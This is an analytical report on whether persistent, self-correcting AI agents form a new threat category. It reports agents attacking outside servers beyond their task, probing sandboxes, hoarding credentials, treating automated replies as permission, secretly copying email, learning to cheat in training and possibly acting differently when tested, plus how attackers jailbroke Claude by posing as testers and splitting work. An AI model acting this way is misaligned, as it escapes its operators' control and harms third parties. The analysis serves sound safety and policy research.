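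Astra looks far worse than Sol in AISI's simulation and far better in OpenAI's test. One reason may be ability, since completing an attack takes skill and a weaker model's failed attempts don't count. Ability can't be the only reason, because AISI also found that Astra carried out a range of unsanctioned activities more often than the older models. Another possible reason is that Astra learned to behave well in situations resembling the incident without becoming more cautious in general. After the incident, OpenAI said it was expanding training that rewards models for stopping safely when a task is broken. This explanation would fit Astra's smaller improvement in OpenAI's simulation of ordinary coding work, where serious flags, or warnings of misaligned behaviour, were roughly half as common as for Sol.

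In the simulation, Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Rewriting the instructions to limit the task explicitly to listed parts of the local environment helped, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack. AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation and acted differently as a result. OpenAI's figures are open to a similar doubt, since OpenAI acknowledges limits from models' awareness that they are in a test.

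One research model supplied about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face figures, but this would be further evidence of a difference between models only if OpenAI had launched similar numbers of both. OpenAI's review of the training is more informative. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files, examined network settings and probed the limits of their tools, and the training reinforced this. So the research model's persistence was partly a learned habit of cheating, not an automatic result of long reasoning and self-correction.

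Both explanations are partly right. Training gives a model some tendency to work around obstacles, and the deployment determines how often it meets them and what it can reach by getting past them. A deployment that is safe with one model can therefore be unsafe with its successor. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

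### Persistence without a long-term goal

Many arguments about dangerous AI concern systems with ambitious goals of their own, for which money, computers or influence would be useful. In June 2026 Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a reason on the 80,000 Hours podcast to doubt that current training produces such systems. He said developers run reinforcement learning over trajectories of a week at most, so he would expect this training to teach models to go after quick rewards rather than give them goals that would lead them to seek power. Shah spoke before these incidents became public, but his point applies to them, because an agent can refuse to give up on a set task without wanting anything beyond it.

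Most of what investigators have found supports his view. AISI concluded that its agents acted as they did to solve the challenge they had been set. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to get a passing score. A leading coordinator on the message board appeared to stop pursuing Hugging Face once it became clear that the company's servers were unlikely to host the test. METR cautions that this agent's record ends soon afterwards, so it may have stopped only because it ran out of budget.

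Some agents sacrificed their own score for others, which an agent that only seeks reward would not do, although many of them thought their own score was already lost. OpenAI also found agents collecting access and credentials because these might be useful to the group, whatever their own task was. This is small-scale power-seeking, which Shah thinks requires long-term goals, but the goal here was to pass a test. The group's projects could also outlast any one agent. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent then directed work by hundreds of others.

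Shah's argument also depends on how long the tasks used in training are. OpenAI writes that its long-running models may act on their own for weeks. That describes their use, and a model trained on much shorter tasks can still work for weeks. If developers start to reward models for results that take months, Shah's reason for expecting models to have only short-term aims will weaken.

A later case fits neither picture well. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that on 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent wrote the scripts after its context had been reset, and never ran them. OpenAI suspects a side effect of training models to resist hidden instructions, but is not sure. If so, the cause was neither persistence nor a long-term goal.

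Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls events like the one at Hugging Face "significant loss of control". They do not meet the definition that Bengio and colleagues use, which requires that nobody has a clear way to regain control. OpenAI regained control by stopping the runs. But by then its agents had taken over one of its research clusters, and the company had gone more than a week without noticing the attack on Hugging Face.

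Premise 3 survives Shah's objection because it requires only that an agent pursue its set task through routes that nobody approved. It also comes closer than the first two premises to showing a new route to harm. Programs have long exploited their scoring rules. OpenAI recalls a boat-racing agent from a decade ago that circled to collect points instead of finishing the course. That agent could damage only its own score, whereas the agents of 2026 reached other people's servers and, in AISI's test, tried to deceive a real person, without any human attacker directing them. Nearly all the well-documented cases come from tests or from inside the companies that build the models. Cross cites a Salt Security survey in which about half of security and technology professionals confirmed or suspected an unauthorised action by an agent in the past year, but Salt Security sells protection against such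 actions, and the figure includes unconfirmed suspicions.

An organisation can reduce this danger without determining what goals its agents have. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reports that several American banks are separating their internal agents from critical systems and restricting the credentials they hold. One source told Reuters that banks are also limiting how long agents can keep working. This limit directly targets persistence, but it also rules out some of the long tasks for which the banks might have wanted such agents.

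## What the combination gives to attackers

The persistence that banks are trying to limit is useful to attackers. The fourth premise in the case for a new threat category is that attackers gain from long reasoning, self-correction and tool use. Tests can show that a model completes some part of an attack, but an attacker's gain, called the marginal risk, also depends on what they could have done without the model. Evaluators have published many results on simulated cyberattacks, but hardly anyone has measured that gain.

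### A network attack in 32 steps

AISI's best-known simulation is The Last Ones, a company network of about 20 machines. The agent starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from surveying the machines to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours.

Recovering from mistakes matters so much in a long attack because later steps depend on access or information from earlier ones. Under the repair formula, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes all 32 steps in 19% of runs if it never recovers from a mistake, 44% if it repairs half of its mistakes, and 85% if it repairs nine in ten. These figures assume that all steps are equally hard, but real steps vary in difficulty, and agents tend to stall at particular ones.

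In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few runs, the difference between 3 and 6 could easily be due to chance. But the later version also finished a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which no model had done before.

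AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model AISI tested finished The Last Ones on fewer than 30 million tokens. Two studies of how success changes with the token budget provide the clearest evidence that the extra tokens help.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports tests in which AISI and the security company Irregular each ran older and newer models on their own private tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, with summaries to keep long runs within the context window. Each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the success rate. Around 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less from large budgets. AISI says that until recently many models levelled off quickly because they lost track of their progress, recovered badly from failures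 and planned poorly over long tasks. The gain from a larger budget therefore depends partly on self-correction.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) is the larger study. Its cyber data cover ten models on 71 short hacking exercises, with five attempts per exercise and up to 50 million tokens for each, and five models on The Last Ones with up to 100 million. All ten models were still improving on the exercises when they reached the token limit, as were three of the five on The Last Ones. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, because it could not get further, and the later version of Mythos Preview after completing most of the steps.

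Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million also lengthened the best models' time horizon at 80% success on AISI's exercises from about 2 hours to 14. The longest exercise AISI described in May would take an expert 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation. At the 50-million limit in the March study, an attempt cost only about $10 on average and never more than $60.

### Networks that fight back

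The Last Ones has no defenders watching it and few of the security products a company would normally run. Its builders also planted a route for the attacker to find. Perhaps most importantly, an agent isn't penalized for setting off an alarm, so repeated attempts only use up tokens, whereas in a real network they might reveal it. If each failed attempt had a 2% chance of alerting someone, an agent would have only about a 36% chance of staying unnoticed through 50 of them. So the simulation probably overstates how much persistence helps against a company that watches its network.

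AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), dated 1 December, describes its newest and harder simulation, a network with stronger security and no planted attack route. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The agents formed hypotheses about the systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier simulations.

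Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the test. GPT-6.2 Astra's success is some of the best evidence in this debate for an unpredicted jump. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had also been well above AISI's earlier trend, in which the time horizon for cyber tasks doubled every 4.7 months. But a mistake in the Zero Energy network let the agents reach protected internal services from the start, which made the test easier than the one AISI had made its prediction about. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and one of the Windows protections. An automated product guarded the machines, but no security team responded to what it found.

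The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on computer security, helped review the design. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, called the result a significant step up. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

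### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-documented real case predates these tests. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations, and attributed the operation to the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and a handful of confirmed break-ins.

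Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It surveyed networks, looked for weaknesses, and sorted stolen data by its value to intelligence officers. People chose the targets and built the harness. They also decided when to move from surveying to attacking, whether to use stolen passwords, and what data to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and its operators for two to ten minutes.

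The operators got Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for legitimate security firms testing their clients' defences. Their harness also divided the attack into small jobs that looked harmless individually. This exploited the same weakness in step-by-step monitoring that OpenAI later found with its own agents, except that here people had arranged the steps deliberately. The sustained activity eventually exposed the group.

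If people did only 10% to 20% of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. But Anthropic inferred this split from the volume and speed of requests, and it could see only the group's use of Claude, not any work people did elsewhere. Some of that work was probably checking, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

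Outside security specialists were sceptical. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders look for the same intruder and check the report's claims. Dan Tentler, who runs a security firm, doubted that attackers could get so much more useful work out of the model than other users do. The attackers' tools were mostly standard open-source software, so a defender might have detected them in the usual ways.

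Anthropic concludes that less experienced and less wealthy groups can now potentially mount attacks of this size. The campaign is weak evidence for that, because Anthropic describes the group behind it as well-resourced and professionally coordinated. It suggests instead that AI let skilled people do more. There is also no estimate of how many of the 30 targets the group would have broken into without Claude.

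Two reports of later attacks give too little detail to show what the AI contributed. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, an American defence contractor that sells cyber services, mentions suspected Chinese use of autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country in August 2026. Engadget attributes a long outage at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to an AI-powered hack.

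### How quickly the ability spreads

The companies that run the most capable models can monitor their customers and ban them, as Anthropic did, but this doesn't work for open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run privately. How long open-weight models take to catch up therefore indicates how long company safeguards can keep an ability from attackers.

AISI measured this delay for two of them in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On short hacking exercises, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated networks, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, released seven months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a model five months older on the short exercises but did worse on The Last Ones. Overall, AISI put the delay at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. AISI tested only a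 few networks, so the larger gap on them is less certain, but it fits the idea that open-weight models are further behind at sustaining a long task than at individual skills.

Price is a smaller barrier here than for the mathematics problems discussed earlier. A run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. The models' safeguards rarely interfered with AISI's testing.

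Moonshot AI in China released another model, Kimi K3, on 16 July. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished once in ten attempts. At that rate, an attacker making ten independent attempts would have about a 65% chance of at least one success, if nobody noticed the failures. So a model intended for open release could complete an attack that no model had completed before April.

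Kimi K3 was much further behind at turning known software flaws into working attacks. ExploitBench measures how far models get with 41 such flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. The best American models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of their own choosing, on 20 of the 41 on average, while Kimi K3 never did.

ExploitBench suggests that cheaper models are much worse than the leading ones at turning a flaw into an attack. This bears on the common claim that restricting the leading models achieves little because cheaper ones find many of the same flaws. Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme of the Aspen Institute, cites tests by the security software companies Graphistry and Semgrep, in which GLM-5.2 did well against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at investigating incidents and finding vulnerabilities, at half the cost. However, GLM-5.2 is a leading open-weight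 model, not a small one, and the tests measured finding and investigating, which defenders do as well.

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in June that it was already too late to keep these abilities from malicious users. Evidence from July and August suggests he was early, since the best open-weight models were still well behind Mythos Preview. But a lag of several months is not long. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so if the lag stayed between four and seven months, an open-weight model would be able to solve Zero Energy between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the most recent jumps.

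### Defenders with the same tools

Anthropic justifies releasing such models by saying that defenders need the same abilities. Its investigators used Claude to analyse the data from the espionage case. According to AISI, defenders have reported significant advances in using recent models to find vulnerabilities.

Whether the two sides' gains cancel out depends a good deal on who uses the model first. Suppose a program has 20 exploitable flaws and a model can find 18 of them. If the program's maker runs the model first and fixes those 18, an attacker who runs the same model later gains nothing unless it finds one of the other two. On Epoch AI's mathematics test, GPT-5 Pro solved mostly the same problems each time. If a model also finds mostly the same flaws each time, early access helps defenders a lot, and they can use it in the months before open-weight models catch up.

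After a flaw is found, however, someone has to write the repair and every customer has to install it, and attackers can exploit the flaw in the meantime. Haigh advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days, and to take old systems offline if they can't be repaired or monitored. A hospital or a small manufacturer may be unable to do either. Cheaper attacks also make such places more attractive targets, just as falling costs made poorer people more attractive to the fraudster in the earlier example.

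Premise 4 is largely right about cyberattacks. Long reasoning and recovery from errors clearly improve what models can do in simulated attacks, and the 2025 campaign suggests that a skilled group has already used an agent to work at a larger scale. No one has measured how much the newest agents would help an unskilled criminal, or an attacker facing a competent security team. The danger is urgent, but it doesn't yet call for a different response. Haigh himself says that his advice is not new and that the necessary tools and standards already exist.

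### What novices gained in the laboratory

Unlike cyber, biology has a large experiment that compared people with and without AI. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without their usual filters for dangerous content.

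Three of the tasks formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% without it), but that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

A null result from so few successes can't rule out a real benefit. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group to finish. They calculate that, at the rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps, even when they did not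 finish.

The result surprised people who had followed the models' test scores. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, as one of the trial's organisers wrote for METR (2026). Participants had access to o3, so some were using a reasoning model. But those who used the models more did not succeed more often at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Watching someone handle cells may teach a beginner more than reading an explanation.

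The trial is weak evidence about the agents of 2026. GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. Participants asked questions in a chat window and did the work by hand, with no agent planning the project or checking the results. Hong and colleagues warn against using their findings to estimate the worst case or the effect of adding tools. For example, the models often got DNA sequences wrong in the assembly task. An agent with suitable software could catch some of those errors, though it still couldn't do the physical lab work.

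Results on computer-based tasks are very different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on biology problems relevant to weapons as novices with only the internet. The models often did even better alone, which suggests that the novices were holding them back. An agent that took over the computer work might remove that problem. No laboratory trial of comparable size with 2026 models appears to have been published, so nobody knows how much of the gain would carry over to laboratory work.

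One result also supports the earlier point that longer reasoning adds less where a model can't check its answers. On a set of difficult medical questions, McFadyen and colleagues raised the token budget from 16,000 to 10 million, and the score rose by 0.3 points out of 100. The test covered medical advice rather than laboratory work, and another AI model did the marking. But laboratory work can also be hard to check, because a failure may take days to show up and it may not be clear which step went wrong. Premise 4 is unproven for biology. AI may well help novices, and probably helps trained people more, but there is no good evidence yet that long reasoning and self-correction are the reason.

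## Classifying by capability or by deployment pattern

A model that does little to improve a beginner's chances of success in a laboratory can still be dangerous on a poorly defended network. In OpenAI's test, models attacked outside infrastructure far less often inside ChatGPT's harness than without it. Anyone deciding which systems need strict safeguards must therefore first choose whether to classify models or the ways people use them.

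Classifying by capability sorts models by the most dangerous things they could do if their abilities were fully drawn out (evaluators call this elicitation), with the best possible harness and as much inference compute as helps. A model then has one class wherever it runs. Classifying by deployment pattern sorts whole systems by what they can do, and are likely to do, with the tools, permissions, running time, inference budget, number of copies and human supervision their operators have chosen, so the same model can belong to several classes at once.

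A little notation makes the difference exact. Let P(m, s) be the chance that model m completes some dangerous task in set-up s, which covers the harness, tools and budget. The model's capability at that task is its highest chance in any set-up:

C(m) = max P(m, s) over all s

A deployment has one set-up, so its chance of completing the task is at most C(m). An evaluator can try only a few set-ups, so the best test result is also at most C(m), and nobody knows how far below C(m) it is. This is only an illustration, and it leaves out how likely the system is to attempt the task, which the deployment approach has to include.

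### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. Its scores reflect how many actions a model needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, gives results for two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other uses OpenAI's context management, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

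| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider's context management |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

Astra scored 34 points more with reasoning switched off on OpenAI's context management than with maximum reasoning on the standard harness. The higher scores also cost less. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) suggests why. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old material raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output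 tokens.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's figure came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. So the better model added 55 points, and the better harness added another 37, which was nearly all that remained.

ARC Prize reports both results to compare models on equal terms and to see how well each does with the features its developer built for it. Someone classifying by capability needs the higher figure, since a weak harness understates a model's abilities. But an evaluator who had used only the standard harness could not have known that 99.9% was possible. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims an even larger jump for Claude Opus 5, from 30.16%, though that figure deserves caution because it comes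 from the harness's makers. Puzzle games also differ greatly from break-ins, where a better harness might add more or less.

### Gains from outside the model

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, treat such results as a general problem for AI rules. Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind and two at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The authors use "model-level governance" to mean tests and safeguards that depend on what a model can do, most of which developers apply before release. They argue that this approach works less well as more progress comes from non-model gains, which are improvements that don't require a better base model. They describe three main kinds of non-model gains.

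Inference gain is the improvement a model gets from using more computation when it runs. *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, then read four of them, picked at random, and wrote an improved one. It did this 16 times to produce a new set, and repeated the process for ten rounds without any outside check on the answers. Its score on the 2025 AIME mathematics contest rose from 43.9% to 73.2%, and on a harder contest from 27.2% to 47.6%. That put it level with much larger reasoning models that answered only once, such as DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini on its high setting.

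The example is a little less striking than it sounds. R1 and o3-mini came out in January 2025, about six months before this version of Qwen3, so the small model had caught up with older models rather than the best of its day. Simply taking the most common of a similar number of answers got it to 68.3% on AIME, though only to 35.0% on the harder contest. The programming gain was also modest, from 49.6% to 56.7%.

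Systems gain comes from tools, prompts, harnesses and specialised fine-tuning. Google's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger. Goemans and colleagues credit it as the first such agent to find a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. They accept that most products built on a model add nothing important to its dangerous abilities. But a good harness costs very little compared with training a model, and anyone can copy the method once it is public.

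Asset gain comes from things the developer doesn't have, such as a government's file of undisclosed software flaws or unpublished data on pathogens. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have. They admit the size of the effect is hard to estimate here. Asset gain also matters for only a few actors, mostly states.

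A developer's tests before release can miss all three, because its staff can't try every harness that millions of users will think of, have limited money for long runs, and can't test with secret data. Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what an actor with given resources could get out of the model in a given time, instead of looking for an absolute limit. A developer might test what a criminal with $10,000 and a month could do. Testers can answer that question, although a clever outsider could still do better than they did. The answer may also become outdated if models start to learn during use, because their weights would then change after the test.

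One objection is that the base model still limits what any harness or budget can achieve. Big Sleep and other well-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. The Qwen3 experiment also supports the objection. On mathematics, the share of problems with at least one correct solution among the 16 stayed fairly level from round to round, while the chance that a given solution was correct rose. This suggests the method mostly spread correct answers that the model could already find.

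Goemans and colleagues reply that more people can do dangerous things as widely available models improve, even if frontier models still determine the greatest possible danger. They want to add to model-level rules, not replace them. Their reply is sound, but they concede much of the objection by shifting the question from how dangerous the worst system is to how many people can run a fairly dangerous one. The evidence on open-weight models supports them on the second question. However, Google DeepMind would gain if some responsibility moved from developers to other firms.

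Their alternatives each have difficulties of their own, most of which they acknowledge:

| Approach | What it covers | Example | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System governance | Products built on a model | The maker of an unusually capable coding agent runs its own danger tests | Finding the few products that matter among a great many |
| Entity governance | The organisation that develops or deploys AI | An internal committee reviews any release with extended reasoning | Box-ticking, and little grip on open-weight models |
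| Agent governance | What people delegate to agents, and how agents interact | Unique agent IDs and limits on access | Few good tests of agents in groups |
| Cloud governance | The rented computers that models run on | Identity checks and alerts for unusual computing patterns | Privacy law, and misuse that looks like ordinary heavy use |

### The same model in four deployments

Suppose a model, with a good harness and a large budget, can take over a lightly defended company network in half its attempts. Its developer offers it in four forms. The ratings in the table are illustrative.

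| Deployment | Class by capability | Class by deployment | Reason for the second rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat assistant without tools | High | Low | It only writes text, and a person has to act on it |
| Coding agent in an isolated environment | High | Moderate | It can damage the project it works on, and little else unless the isolation fails |
| Unattended agent with internet access | High | High | It can reach other people's systems, and nobody is watching |
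| A thousand cooperating copies | High | Very high | The copies can share discoveries and divide the work |

The approaches disagree most about the chat assistant. The low rating is reasonable for the typical user, who couldn't carry out a network attack even with written instructions. But a skilled attacker could paste the commands into a terminal and report the results to the assistant. If the developer also sells direct access to the model, a customer can connect it to tools in an afternoon. The low rating therefore applies only to the chat product, not to every way of using the underlying model.

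The coding agent's rating depends on its isolation, but OpenAI also intended the agents that attacked Hugging Face to be isolated. To know whether the isolation will work, evaluators have to test it against this model or one at least as capable, so the deployment rating requires information about capability.

Both approaches classify the unattended agent the same way, but only because this model is highly capable. A much weaker model running unattended with access to a company's payment system might fall below every capability threshold and still pay the wrong supplier. The Replit agent that deleted a production database needed no exceptional skill to do so.

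A model's capability rating is the same whether one unattended agent is running or a thousand, because the weights are the same. If each of 1,000 copies makes one of the 1-in-1,000 attempts from the earlier sandbox example, the chance that at least one gets out is again 63%. If the copies work separately, one gets out on average. If the first to find a gap tells the rest, all 1,000 get out whenever one does. The average is then 632, so a defender who had prepared for one escaped agent could face hundreds.

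The proposed threat category of "long-reasoning, self-correcting models" would include the chat assistant, which can't act, but leave out the weak agent with access to payments.

### Scales of autonomy

Several researchers have published scales that grade agents by how independently they work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user. At level 1, the user is an operator who does the planning and calls on the agent for help. The user is a collaborator at level 2, a consultant at level 3, an approver at level 4, and at level 5 an observer who can do little more than switch the agent off.

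Feng and colleagues present autonomy as a choice by the developer. They imagine an agent helping with a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy, with the same model and tools at each level of autonomy. At level 1 it suggests search terms while the user does the research. At level 3 it writes the plan and does most of the work, but asks the user which topics to pursue. They propose that an outside body certify the level at which an agent operates.

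On this scale, the chat assistant is at level 1. The coding agent could be anywhere from level 2 to level 5, depending on how often it checks with the programmer. The unattended agent and the thousand copies are both at level 5, but so is an unsupervised coding agent that can reach nothing outside its sandbox. The level of autonomy is therefore a poor measure of danger without a list of what the agent can reach. Feng and colleagues make a related distinction between autonomy and agency, their word for the capacity to act. An agent that runs unsupervised all day but can use only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency.

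Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade an agent separately on autonomy, efficacy (roughly, its power to affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. They apply the scheme to a chatbot without tools, a model with tools, a self-driving car and the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Separate grades can show, for instance, that a self-driving car is highly autonomous in one narrow field. They are less convenient for an official who needs a single cut-off.

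Some scales mix permission with ability. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents that could send email, run commands and manage files, uses a six-level scale proposed by Mirsky in 2025. An agent at level 2 can complete well-defined tasks on its own. At level 3 it must also recognise when a situation is beyond it and hand over to a person. The study places its agents at level 2 because they could not reliably tell when to defer to their owners, yet they held permissions that would have suited a more careful agent. This mismatch is a warning sign, and detecting it requires looking at both capability and permissions.

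Measurement has also lagged behind the definitions. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field, reports that most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks. An organisation that uses these benchmarks to classify a deployment is in practice classifying the model.

### The case for capability

The conditions of a deployment don't apply to stolen weights. Someone who steals the model behind an isolated coding agent can run it without the isolation, monitoring or time limits. How well a developer should guard its weights therefore depends on what the model could do if someone else ran it. The same is true of whether to publish the weights, because nobody can then impose conditions on everyone who downloads a copy.

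Deployments can also change overnight. A firm may connect an isolated coding agent to its live website without retraining anything or telling the developer. A regulator's classification of the earlier deployment would then be out of date. Changing two context settings was enough to triple Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games.

A further problem is that only a few companies train frontier models, while many thousands of organisations use them. If 10,000 firms deploy an agent and 1% get its permissions wrong, somebody has to find 100 faulty deployments. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, so deployers would be poorly prepared to classify themselves. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, criticised many proposed rules for failing to address the technical and strategic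 realities of building powerful AI safely. One such reality is that developers use new models on their own servers before there is any product to classify.

### The case for deployment

Harm requires access and opportunity as well as ability. The blog post *AI Safety Is a Category Error* gives the extreme example of a system that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". That deployment can't do much damage, however capable the model is. Strict safeguards designed for a hacking agent would waste money there, and making every school and clinic pay for them would discourage harmless uses.

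The best-known defence of this view is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argue that a model usually lacks the information it would need to refuse misuse. A phishing email is an ordinary email whose link leads somewhere harmful, and the model that writes the email never sees the web page. To stop it from writing such messages, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails, including marketing emails. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, in email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. They also think developers have little incentive to find out how much harm an attacker could do with a model, since the developers might find a danger they can't fix. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore leave such tests to third parties.

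The 2025 espionage campaign fits this argument well, because its operators split the attack into harmless-looking tasks for the model. Other parts of the argument are more dated. Narayanan and Kapoor cited their own finding that open models added little marginal risk in cybersecurity, but that was before open-weight models could complete a simulated attack on a company network.

Their claim is also narrower than the title suggests. They are mostly concerned with misuse, say the argument applies less strongly to accidents, and allow exceptions such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the context. Persistence is a harder case for their argument. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had the relevant context and wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. They lacked a strong enough tendency to stop, which training can change. In a reply, *AI Safety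 is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) similarly argued that some safety measures belong at the model level and others at the level of the system or its setting, and that blanket statements for or against either are unhelpful.

A second good argument for classifying by deployment is that nobody can measure a model's capability ceiling. A particular deployment has a known harness and budget, so an evaluator can at least measure its abilities. This advantage shrinks for an agent that can install its own tools or recruit other agents, because it can change its set-up during the run.

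Neither approach accounts well for a model's inclinations. GPT-6 Astra is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, yet OpenAI found that it went beyond its authorised target less often, while AISI's simulation gave the opposite ranking. Evaluators could not have predicted either result from a capability class. A deployment class is supposed to cover what a system is likely to do, but that depends partly on the model's weights, so the operator can't work it out from a list of tools and permissions.

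### Combining the two

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the clearest hybrids, a scheme from ExxonMobil that gives every AI system two grades. The first, from C1 to C5, records what the system can do. The second, from A1 to A5, records how much independence the company allows it, from running single tasks on command to making decisions under a general policy. The capability grade limits the permission grade, so a C3 system can be graded A3 at most. Managers then choose a lower permission grade if the risk calls for it.

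Zheng and colleagues give two examples. One system finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It is capable of C4 work but runs at A3, with a person approving important actions, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers who have to review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is graded C3 and may only give advice (A2), since nobody can undo a mistake in sizing equipment once the equipment is down the well. The company can later change either permission without reassessing capability. They also grade each system as a whole, and the first reached C4 although each agent in it was only C3.

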